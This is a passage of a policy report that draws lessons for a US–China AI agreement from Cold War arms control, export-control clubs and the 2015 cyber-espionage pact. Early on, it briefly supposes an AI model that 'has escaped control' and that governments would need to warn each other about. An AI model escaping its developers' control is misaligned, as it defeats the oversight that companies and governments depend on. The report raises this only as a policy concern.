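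On 6 June, Johnson's hotline reply reached Moscow 43 minutes after the American and Soviet ambassadors to the UN had begun the meeting it concerned, so the American ambassador told his Soviet counterpart what it said. Neither side had used the hotline in the three weeks of rising tension before the war. Simon and Simon find only partial support for Johnson's claim that the hotline had eased the situation.

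The US–Soviet hotline required little more than a shared scare and some telegraph equipment. Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 even though AI has not yet given them a comparable scare, which suggests that a scare speeds up such a measure but isn't essential to it. Making sure that leaders have the information to send may be harder. In 1967 each leader commanded the ships that the hotline messages were about, but a president cannot warn Beijing about a model that has escaped control until the company running it has noticed and told the government.

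The two governments also had to build on the hotline, which at first only carried messages between leaders. In 1971 they agreed on some of the events that should prompt a message, including missile launches that the other side might misread. In 1987 they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, staffed day and night to exchange routine notifications. Kennedy had called the hotline a first step, and Schelling complained in 1984 that few more had followed.

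### Rules for warships

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and the two sides' ships and aircraft made threatening moves at close range. The naval historian David Winkler, cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, blames the rapid growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban crisis and the war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets closer together. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this to the practical nature of the talks and their low political profile.

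The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, was mostly about seamanship. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships shadowing another fleet had to keep a safe distance and stay out of its formations, and captains manoeuvring close together had to use accepted international signals. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Each navy normally gave three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger shipping or aircraft.

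Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, so admirals usually learned of near misses before foreign ministers did. Delegations from the two navies met once a year to review the incidents. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) recounts how an American admiral won his Soviet counterpart's confidence at the first review by deceiving him. The meeting nevertheless led to a 1973 protocol that extended protection to merchant ships.

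Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement. According to Pedrozo (2012), incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, and the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that the number was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably explains only part of the decline. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one of the causes that Winkler identifies, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving anyway. Incidents also continued. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Book Review* (2018) of Winkler's history mentions more than 300 since 1972, including encounters with the Chinese navy.

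The rules for passing safely at sea also applied only on the high seas and did not settle who owned disputed waters. In early 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships rammed both of them. According to Air University's review of Winkler's book, the agreement gave no clear guidance in such waters.

The annual meetings outlasted the Soviet Union, and American and Russian officers were still holding them in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* records that eleven other NATO members, including Britain, France and Germany, eventually signed their own agreements with Moscow. These allies copied a bilateral arrangement after it had proved useful, without first negotiating a common position.

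The model has been harder to transfer to China. In January 1998 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold consultations on safety at sea, but this created a forum for discussion without adopting the Soviet-era rules. Pedrozo, in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, opposes going further. The Soviet navy sailed all over the world, and Soviet and American ships followed each other, so both sides gained from restraint. China's navy mostly met American ships near China. Some American analysts think Beijing harasses them there to make surveillance riskier. If so, Beijing has little reason to sign rules that make encounters safer. China's navy now operates much further from home, which weakens the argument somewhat.

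The United States and China are more evenly exposed to the risks of AI. Both have companies and armed forces that use it widely, and criminals can turn it against either country. But they have no equivalent of the naval officers who looked after the US–Soviet agreement. Those officers had similar training and authority over the ships they were discussing, and they expected to meet again the following year. The American centre that tests models cannot give orders to the companies that build them, and its nearest Chinese counterpart is a loose network of institutes. An annual review of AI incidents would need people on both sides who have the technical knowledge to understand what went wrong and the standing to get it changed.

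### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a switch that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. American laboratories developed the first ones around 1960, when members of Congress were worried about how lightly American soldiers guarded U.S. weapons at allied bases in Europe. Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in June 1962.

In December of that year John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. American scientists reportedly also discussed it with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists from both blocs. The reasoning was that a missile fired by a Soviet officer without permission would kill as many Americans as one fired on orders, and a lock would stop only the unauthorized launch. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks,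 although there is little public evidence of how much the American hints contributed.

China reportedly asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration is said to have refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. American nuclear laboratories did, however, work with Chinese counterparts on techniques for securing nuclear material from 1994 until 1999, when the exchanges ended amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

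Washington had treated the two rivals differently partly because the kind of help involved was different. McNaughton told Moscow that a coded lock was possible and worth having, and left Soviet engineers to build one. Practical help for China would have meant discussing how warheads work, because a lock has to fit inside a particular warhead. The Soviet Union also had a far larger nuclear arsenal than China, and an unauthorised Soviet launch was the greater danger to the United States.

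With AI, the line between an idea and a working tool is less clear. An American official could tell Chinese counterparts that laboratories should keep model weights on isolated computers, or require two people to approve a transfer, without revealing anything about the model. Both governments would benefit if criminals found it harder to steal a powerful system, but even this advice has a drawback for Washington, because American spies would also find Chinese models harder to steal. Sharing training methods is riskier. RAND warned that some of the techniques that make a model more obedient also make it more useful, whereas a lock does not increase a bomb's yield.

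### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missiles, so it did not reduce the stock of nuclear explosives.

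Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the sites to check it. The inspectors then watched the missiles and launchers being destroyed. For 13 years they could also inspect a listed site at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year towards the end. After they named a site, their hosts had nine hours to get them there.

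The strictest monitoring was at a missile factory in Votkinsk, near the Urals. The plant made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived nearby, watched the gates around the clock and checked anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Magna, Utah.

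Several things made this possible. NATO had begun to deploy new missiles in Europe in 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to trade its own away. The overall nuclear balance was even enough for the Soviet Union to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States without leaving itself defenceless. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race, and accepted a degree of inspection that earlier Soviet leaders had called spying. The missiles were large, and the two governments could agree on what counted as one. A total ban was also easier to check than a ceiling of, say, 500 missiles, because finding a single missile would prove a violation.

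Few of these conditions hold for AI. The United States is ahead and refuses to bargain over its chip controls, so Beijing would be opening its data centres to a stronger rival for an uncertain return. Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles, but they have countless legitimate uses, and nobody is proposing to ban them. An agreement might instead ban all training runs above a certain very large size, so that inspectors who found one would have evidence of a violation without needing to know about any others.

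In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the treaty. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. The right to inspect had expired in 2001, so neither government could demand a visit to settle the matter. After five years of argument, the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. It had detected what it considered a clear violation but could not get Russia to stop.

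The United States was also dissatisfied because China had never joined the treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US Pacific Command, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated it. A limit on AI that bound only the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Many people who work on AI policy distrust nuclear comparisons altogether. Governments ordered and owned the missiles that the INF Treaty abolished, so no company lost customers. Private companies build frontier models and sell them to the public, and a company that holds back may lose business to a competitor. Inspectors can also check for new missiles by watching factory gates, as they did at Votkinsk, but they have no comparable place to count copies of a model's weights.

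These differences are a serious problem for an INF-style treaty on AI, but they matter much less for agreements like the hotline or the naval rules, which never depended on counting weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the 1972 agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or how it armed them. A Soviet captain could obey it without disclosing how many torpedoes his ship carried. Similarly, the United States and China could promise to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks without revealing anything about their models.

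The naval rules depended on being able to see who had broken them. When a ship cut across another's bow, the other ship's captain could read its number and photograph it, which gave the attachés evidence to discuss. An electricity company that finds an AI agent in its systems may need weeks to learn whether a foreign government, a criminal gang or a faulty commercial product is responsible, and may never be sure. Admiral Gorshkov, who signed the naval agreement for the Soviet Union, could also order his captains to obey it. Under an AI agreement, Washington would have to persuade or compel private companies, and Beijing would have to answer for anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it abroad.

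## Export-control clubs that China joined or was kept out of

Washington and Moscow negotiated the hotline, the naval rules and the missile treaty with each other. China had no part in writing the rules on nuclear and missile exports. A handful of states that made the technology agreed on how to sell it, and China later adopted most of the text. People who want the United States and its allies to settle rules for AI first and bring Beijing in afterwards hope for a similar result.

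### Joining the nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier states created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) the following year, as Hibbs (2010) explains in *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The Soviet Union was one of the seven, so the group was never limited to American allies.

The group has no secretariat, and its two sets of guidelines are not legally binding. One covers goods made specifically for nuclear use, such as reactors, and the other covers dual-use goods that ordinary industry also buys, such as certain valves and pressure gauges. A member that exports specifically nuclear goods is supposed to make sure that the buyer protects them, accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and asks permission before passing them on. Since 1992 members have also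 been supposed to refuse nuclear sales to any country other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless it opens all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. Members must agree by consensus to change the guidelines or admit a new member.

China was among the suppliers that most worried the US government. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan, 2002) lists seven countries that received Chinese nuclear exports in the 1980s and 1990s. Pakistan reportedly received a basic bomb design and, in 1995, about 5,000 magnets for an enrichment laboratory closed to inspectors.

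American negotiators asked China in 1995 to join either the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) or the Zangger Committee, a smaller body that interprets the export rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China was building a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. The Zangger Committee, unlike the NSG, did not require those safeguards, so China chose it and joined in October 1997.

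Even so, China adopted much of the NSG's rulebook before joining the group. In September 1997 it issued export regulations whose list of nuclear goods matched the NSG's in substance. Washington also wanted controls on dual-use goods before a summit that October, but Chinese officials said they could not draw up a list and get it through the ministries in time. An American negotiator, Dick Stratford, offered them the NSG's own list, which more than 30 countries had accepted and which already existed in Chinese. They replied that they could not slavishly copy other people's work. When China published its list the next year, its entries matched the NSG's "right down to the indentations", according to testimony by John Wolf, the State Department's head of non-proliferation, in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

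In return, China gained access to American civil nuclear exports. The two countries had signed a cooperation agreement in 1985, but American companies could not export under it until the president vouched for China's conduct. Bill Clinton did so in January 1998. By then China had also called off the sale of two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant to Iran.

Chinese officials began asking how the NSG treated contracts signed before a country joined. China applied for membership on 26 January 2004, signed a contract with Pakistan for a second Chashma reactor on 5 May and became a member on 28 May. Congressman Gary Ackerman asked Wolf whether American officials had read the contract. Wolf had not, and did not know of anyone who had asked to see it. Ackerman thought Washington was giving away its leverage. Wolf answered that last-minute conditions about other disputes would only have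 stopped the nuclear cooperation already under way.

After joining, China amended its regulations to make full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also added a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that could end up in a weapons programme.

### More reactors for Pakistan

When China joined, it told the other members that its existing agreement with Pakistan covered the second Chashma reactor, some small research reactors and their fuel. In October 2008 it agreed to build two more power reactors there. Ten members asked for an explanation at the group's June 2010 meeting in New Zealand, and China replied that its nuclear trade would comply with its commitments (The Washington Times, 2010). That September its foreign ministry said the new reactors were based on a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research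 Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. Thomas Countryman, a senior American official, said that members had never agreed to an open-ended exemption (The Hindu). China's projects at Chashma now include five reactors, and the United States accepts only the first two as consistent with the rules.

The United States had made its own complaint harder to press in 2008, when it persuaded the group, China included, to exempt India from full-scope safeguards, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty either. But the members had debated and approved India's exemption, while China never asked for one. Hibbs reports that some members did not want it to ask. A request would have started a long argument about diluting the rules, and a refusal might have led China to leave the group while its share of world nuclear trade was growing fast. The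 other members had some leverage, because China needed their uranium and reactor technology, but the construction went ahead.

### Kept out of the missile club

Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 after four years of negotiations. Its members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the technology to make them. China was originally one of the countries whose missile programmes the founders hoped to slow, according to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* They soon became concerned about China's missile sales as well. The sales Yuan records include medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia and 34 shorter-range M-11s that reached Pakistan in November 1992.

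Washington alternated between punishing Chinese companies and letting Chinese rockets launch American satellites, a profitable business that depended on American export licences.

| Date | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Imposed sanctions over transfers to Pakistan, then waived them | Promised to follow the original MTCR guidelines |
| 1993–94 | Imposed sanctions over M-11 components, then waived them | Repeated the promise and agreed to judge a missile by its inherent capability |
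| January 1995 | Agreed to let China launch 15 American-built satellites by the end of 2001 | |
| 1998 | Offered more launches if China joined the MTCR | Declined, then said it would "actively consider" joining |
| November 2000 | Waived new sanctions and resumed reviewing launch applications | Promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles |
| September 2001 | Imposed sanctions over parts for Pakistan | |
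| August 2002 | | Published missile export controls modelled on the MTCR's |

Wolfsthal (1994) wrote in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that "history repeated itself" with the second of these bargains. By the third, American officials were openly waiting to see whether China would keep its word. The November 2000 pledge used the MTCR's weight and range limits without mentioning the MTCR. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that an embassy spokesman, asked why China did not join, said there was no rush and that other countries had drawn up the regime without China.

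The satellite launches became a scandal in Washington. After Chinese rockets failed in 1995 and 1996, the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes investigated and shared their findings with China without the necessary licence, which critics said could help China improve its missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, records penalties of $20 million for Loral and $32 million for Hughes and Boeing. Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department in 1999. China later reported 28 successful launches in a row, although that alone does not show how much the American advice helped.

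In 2004 China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The members failed to reach consensus on the application at their meeting in Seoul that October, and decided not to take it up at their meeting in Madrid a year later. China's list of controlled missile technology was by then virtually identical to theirs, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. But Chinese officials took a narrow view of which dual-use goods had military uses, especially when the buyer was in Iran. Britain and Russia gave China more credit for its progress than the United States did, but agreed that it still had much to do.

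Zaborsky wanted the MTCR's members to let China in, arguing that exclusion would only encourage it to keep selling. Opponents expected China to interpret the rules narrowly and feared that it would block stricter ones, since the MTCR also works by consensus. Beijing had reasons to doubt the benefits of joining too. Brazil had joined hoping to get foreign space technology, but Washington then pressed it to curb its rocket programme.

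### How Chinese exports changed

Studies agree that Chinese suppliers broadly moved from selling complete missiles and production lines to selling components, most of them dual-use, and that they sold to fewer countries. Yuan found in 2001 that Iran, Pakistan and North Korea were among the few remaining buyers. However, nobody has a complete record of illicit exports, as Salisbury and Jones (2016) warn in *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation*.

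The sellers also changed. In the 1980s and 1990s they were mostly large state companies, but Salisbury and Jones find far fewer reports of such companies after about 2005 and more of private manufacturers and middlemen. Part of the reason is that China had many more private firms. Between 1998 and 2010 the number of private industrial companies rose from 10,700 to 272,300, while state-controlled ones fell from 64,700 to 20,300.

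The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a briefing on nuclear and missile proliferation, cites official American sources as saying that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in these transfers. Chinese companies are still involved. Officials cited by Salisbury and Jones once estimated that some 90 per cent of the goods for Iran's and North Korea's weapons programmes passed through China. The United States sanctioned 17 China-based entities over Iran's missile programme in three rounds between February and May 2025. In April 2026 the State Department called Chinese suppliers Iran's main source for a range of missile equipment.

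Weak enforcement may reflect a lack of means or a lack of interest. In 2005 the customs post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles, and Chinese officials relied mainly on foreign intelligence to find illegal sales. Lack of means has become a less convincing excuse as China has grown richer. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that if a government fails to make the effort for 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice".

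Membership seems to have mattered less than the years of bargaining before it. China's nuclear exports had already improved when Wolf testified, shortly before China joined the NSG. Its government stopped supplying complete missile systems without ever joining the MTCR. China disregarded the nuclear rules most openly after it had joined the NSG, with the additional reactors in Pakistan. Membership did expose it to questions from ten other members in 2010, but these did not change its plans.

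### Why China changed

The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* credits pressure from the United States and others for China's first steps after 1992. The timing is consistent with this, since China made its 1992 and 1994 missile promises while under sanctions and its 2000 promise when more sanctions were imminent. But sales to Pakistan resumed after each of the first two promises. Zaborsky notes that most of the companies Washington punished did no business with Americans, so they had little to lose. Sanctions continued under the Obama administration, which imposed them on Chinese entities 18 times between 2009 and early 2015.

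Rewards worked better when China had little to give up. It cancelled its deals with Iran to get American reactor technology, but the offer of more satellite launches did not bring it into the MTCR in 1998. Missile sales earned China money and influence in the Middle East. Yuan adds that they had become a niche for China because the MTCR's members were limiting their own sales.

China's wish for status is easiest to see in the treaties open to every country. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, after France announced that it would join and the press exposed a Chinese-supplied reactor in Algeria. Staying out would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. The supplier clubs offered less prestige, and for years Beijing criticised them as cartels protecting the West's technological lead. Wolf told Congress that by 2004 China wanted to help write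 the rules of nuclear trade, which fitted its idea of itself as a great power.

China also came to see that some proliferation threatened its own interests. A nuclear-armed North Korea might lead Japan and South Korea to build their own weapons, and China worked hard in the talks meant to prevent that. Pakistan was different because its arsenal ties down India, China's rival. Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that US diplomacy played a lasting part in teaching China to recognise the dangers of proliferation.

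Pressure and rewards probably explain when China acted, since it issued major regulations shortly before summits with American presidents in October 1997 and October 2002. China's own interests better explain where its restraint lasted. They also explain some of the lapses, since Yuan found China less cooperative when it was angry about missile defence or American arms sales to Taiwan.

### The embargo that asked for nothing

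The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) tried to keep strategic goods, including computers, from the Soviet Union and its allies, and had no plan to admit them as members. It grew out of post-war discussions among the United States, Britain and France, and by 1948 Washington was recruiting other West European governments, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* places today's restrictions on AI chips in the same tradition.

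After China entered the Korean War, it faced stricter export controls than the Soviet Union. From 1952, COCOM's sister committee, CHINCOM, enforced an additional list of banned goods known as the "China differential". Japan and Britain disliked losing the trade, and Western exports to China grew despite the controls. CHINCOM became part of COCOM in 1957, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* recounts. The allies later relaxed the controls on China for both commercial and geopolitical reasons.

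*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that COCOM's lists kept growing, which made them harder to enforce and gave members more reason to cheat. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies, and the allies quarrelled. China is a more capable target than the Soviet bloc was, and it trades far more with the countries that would have to enforce an embargo.

COCOM gave Moscow and Beijing no reason to control their own exports, though its defenders could fairly reply that it was meant to slow down an enemy's armed forces and that nobody expected either government to cooperate. According to Lieggi (2010), China had very few controls on military-related trade until the late 1990s, by which time COCOM had closed. China wrote its rules while bargaining with governments that offered it contracts, an end to sanctions and eventually a seat in an export-control club.

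### What differs for AI

In 1975, seven states could write useful rules for nuclear trade because so few countries sold the technology. An AI club that left out China would lack a leading supplier. If American and allied companies agreed to withhold a dangerous kind of model, Chinese developers could supply their customers instead, much as Chinese missile makers once did.

The conditions that nuclear suppliers attach to a sale also depend on knowing who the buyer is. Inspectors can visit a reactor at Chashma, and Pakistan cannot secretly pass it on. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has no buyer to inspect and cannot refuse a resale. Many of China's best models are already published this way, and Beijing's draft export controls would exempt them.

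Private ownership may be less of a problem for AI than it was for missile parts. Beijing struggled to monitor hundreds of thousands of small manufacturers and traders, but only a few companies can build a frontier model, and those in China already answer to the internet regulator. Persuading Beijing to use its power over them may be harder. The obvious reward would be advanced chips, and judging by the satellite affair, Congress would probably oppose a president who offered them.

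China's copying of the nuclear list is the most encouraging part of the record. Its officials needed a text quickly, and dozens of countries had already tried this one out. But lists go out of date, and Hibbs describes how Iran bought pressure gauges for its enrichment programme because the NSG's rule was about 20 years old and did not cover the materials manufacturers had since adopted. A list of dangerous AI capabilities might need revising within months. A common form for reporting AI accidents would last longer, and Chinese regulators could adopt it without joining anything.

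## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither of their governments would hack companies to help its own country's businesses. This is the closest precedent for an agreement on AI, because it involved the same two governments and a digital technology, and neither side had a right to inspect what the other was doing. Chinese hacking of American companies fell, but the decline began more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking it.

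### From an indictment to a summit

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant, which later became part of FireEye, publicly blamed years of corporate theft on Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Obama planned to raise the matter with Xi that June. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance then weakened the US position, and Chinese state media accused Washington of hypocrisy.

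On 19 May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of the same unit with hacking, the first such charges against people working for a foreign state. One officer allegedly took pipe designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building four nuclear reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state firm. Another allegedly stole thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including production data and its lawyers' advice on a trade dispute with Chinese competitors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the unit had also assigned a third officer to do programming for a state company, including a "secret" database on the iron and steel industries. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American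 ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

In April 2015, Obama issued an executive order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of foreign hackers. By late August, his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage* (Hackett, 2015). The planned sanctions were a response to commercial theft only. The administration was working on a separate response to the theft of tens of millions of federal workers' personal records from the Office of Personnel Management, which many American officials privately blamed on China.

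Xi was due in Washington in late September for his first state visit. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, ahead, and the two sides reached "substantial agreement" in an all-night meeting. American officials then held back the sanctions to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit", according to anonymous officials cited by Fortune (2015). Obama continued to threaten action publicly, telling business leaders a week before Xi arrived that he was preparing measures that would seriously strain relations if China did nothing.

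### What the promise covered

Under the text in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". Intellectual property included trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". These qualifications left out a great deal:

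| What happens | Does it break the promise? |
|---|---|
| A spy agency hacks a foreign carmaker and passes the designs to a domestic competitor | Yes |
| A spy agency hacks an aircraft manufacturer to help its own air force | No, the purpose is military |
| A spy agency steals a foreign government's personnel records | No, they are not for commercial use |
| Criminals steal designs without their government's knowledge | No, but the victim's government can ask for help with the investigation |

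Obama said at the summit that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If so, Washington could make the promise without changing anything, while China had to give up something useful. That probably explains why it took a threat of sanctions to get Beijing to agree.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same wording in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Beijing thus appeared to accept for the first time that commercial hacking differs from spying for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). But this acceptance was not firm, since a few days earlier, in Seattle, Xi had described both commercial theft and the hacking of government networks as crimes.

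The promise set no penalties. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all of China's 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this and asked only that the Chinese government refrain from sponsoring hacking and help to stop it. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), Obama said the question was now "are words followed by actions", and reserved the right to impose sanctions, including for past thefts.

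### A dialogue and a slow hotline

The two leaders also set up a ministerial dialogue, which was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. A hotline would deal with stalled requests. China's delegation was to include its civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, and the American delegation was to include the FBI and other intelligence officials.

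Ministers first met in Washington on 1 December 2015. They agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how soon the other side should reply, and planned a joint exercise for the following spring. They left the hotline's purpose and procedures for later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The hotline was running by the third meeting in December 2016, more than a year after the leaders had announced it. At that meeting, ministers proposed regular exchanges of malware samples and suspicious internet addresses but now recommended meeting only once a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

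In October 2017 the new Trump administration and China reaffirmed the 2015 promise and the hotline in a new dialogue that also covered drugs, fugitives and deportations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) mentions hopes of another round in 2018.

The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 will need similar preparation. Officials have to settle what a warning should contain, who receives it and how quickly they must answer, so the channel may well take a year to start working too.

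### How the promise spread

Xi visited Britain four weeks after he left Washington, and the British and Chinese governments made each other a similar promise. The text quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK and China Shake Hands on Cyber IP-Theft Deal* omits the word "knowingly", which the US version includes, so on paper ignorance is a weaker excuse.

In mid-November the leaders of the G20, which includes China, met in Antalya, Turkey, and affirmed that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property through information technology for commercial advantage. Lawfare reproduced the passage. According to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*, Obama said afterwards that the United States had drafted the G20's rules on conduct in cyberspace.

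Other American allies took longer. Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, raised commercial hacking with the Chinese premier in March 2017, and Meng agreed to a matching promise in Sydney a month later (Prime Minister of Australia, *Australia and China Agree to Cooperate on Cyber Security*, 2017). Canada followed in June. CyberScoop noted that Canada's agreement was neither binding nor enforceable, and counted it as Beijing's sixth of this kind in two years, after those with the United States, Britain, Australia, Russia and Brazil.

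In 2015 the United States settled the wording with China, and US allies then asked China for the same promise, much as several NATO members had copied the US–Soviet naval agreement. Once China had made the promise to its main rival, it gave up little by repeating it to Britain or Canada. The suppliers of nuclear technology, by contrast, had written their rules first and brought China in later.

Meanwhile, the United Nations was working on broader rules. In July 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure. None covers commercial theft, which Washington had to negotiate directly with Beijing. Obama, Xi and the G20 all welcomed the experts' report. The UN process appeared to collapse in 2017, according to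 the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (2017), but UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021.

### Fewer intrusions

The most detailed public evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from FireEye's June 2016 review of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 network break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The data came from its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring of clients' networks and its security products.

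Intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 per cent over two years. The finding is more believable because FireEye, which reported it, sells protection against hackers and had no obvious commercial reason to announce a decline.

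It is harder to say how much the promise contributed to the decline. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, and the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as NDTV reported. FireEye suspected that China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military at the time and bringing its scattered hacking units under central control. At the end of 2015 he put them in a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. His anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An officer who had been hacking foreign companies as a sideline might well have stopped for fear of Chinese investigators, even without Xi's promise to Obama.

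FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly on its customers' networks, so a group that learned to avoid detection would look like one that had stopped hacking. Its total also includes spying on governments, which the promise allowed, so the count is a better measure of Chinese hacking in general than of compliance.

Some groups clearly carried on. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, a group gathered files on navigation software, probably to send them out of the network. Both carmakers and missile designers could use such software, and FireEye said that in cases like this it could not be sure of the purpose without seeing who used the data. The reference to commercial intent had made the promise acceptable to governments that wanted to keep spying on each other,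 but it also made violations difficult to prove.

### The accusations of 2018

In August 2017 the Trump administration began investigating China's treatment of American technology, including the theft of trade secrets by hacking (Morrison 2019, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*). In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks. That September the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published a study of China's promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, the study found that China had clearly or probably broken all three. It drew on public reports and on interviews with officials and security companies, so it depended heavily on what China's accusers believed.

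In October 2018, American prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing designs for a jet engine, but the alleged thefts ended in May 2015, before the agreement. A second case, in December, was more damaging for Beijing. Prosecutors accused Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong of working with the Ministry of State Security to break into firms that run other companies' computer systems, and of using that access to reach clients in at least 12 countries. They said the campaign had continued into 2018, and American officials called it a violation of the 2015 agreement.

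Britain said on the same day that the campaign broke China's promises to Britain and to the G20, and several other allies also criticised Beijing. Without these matching promises, Britain could have objected only to the hacking itself. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of making up the facts and said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. Zhu and Zhang have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence against them.

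### Did China stop, or hide better?

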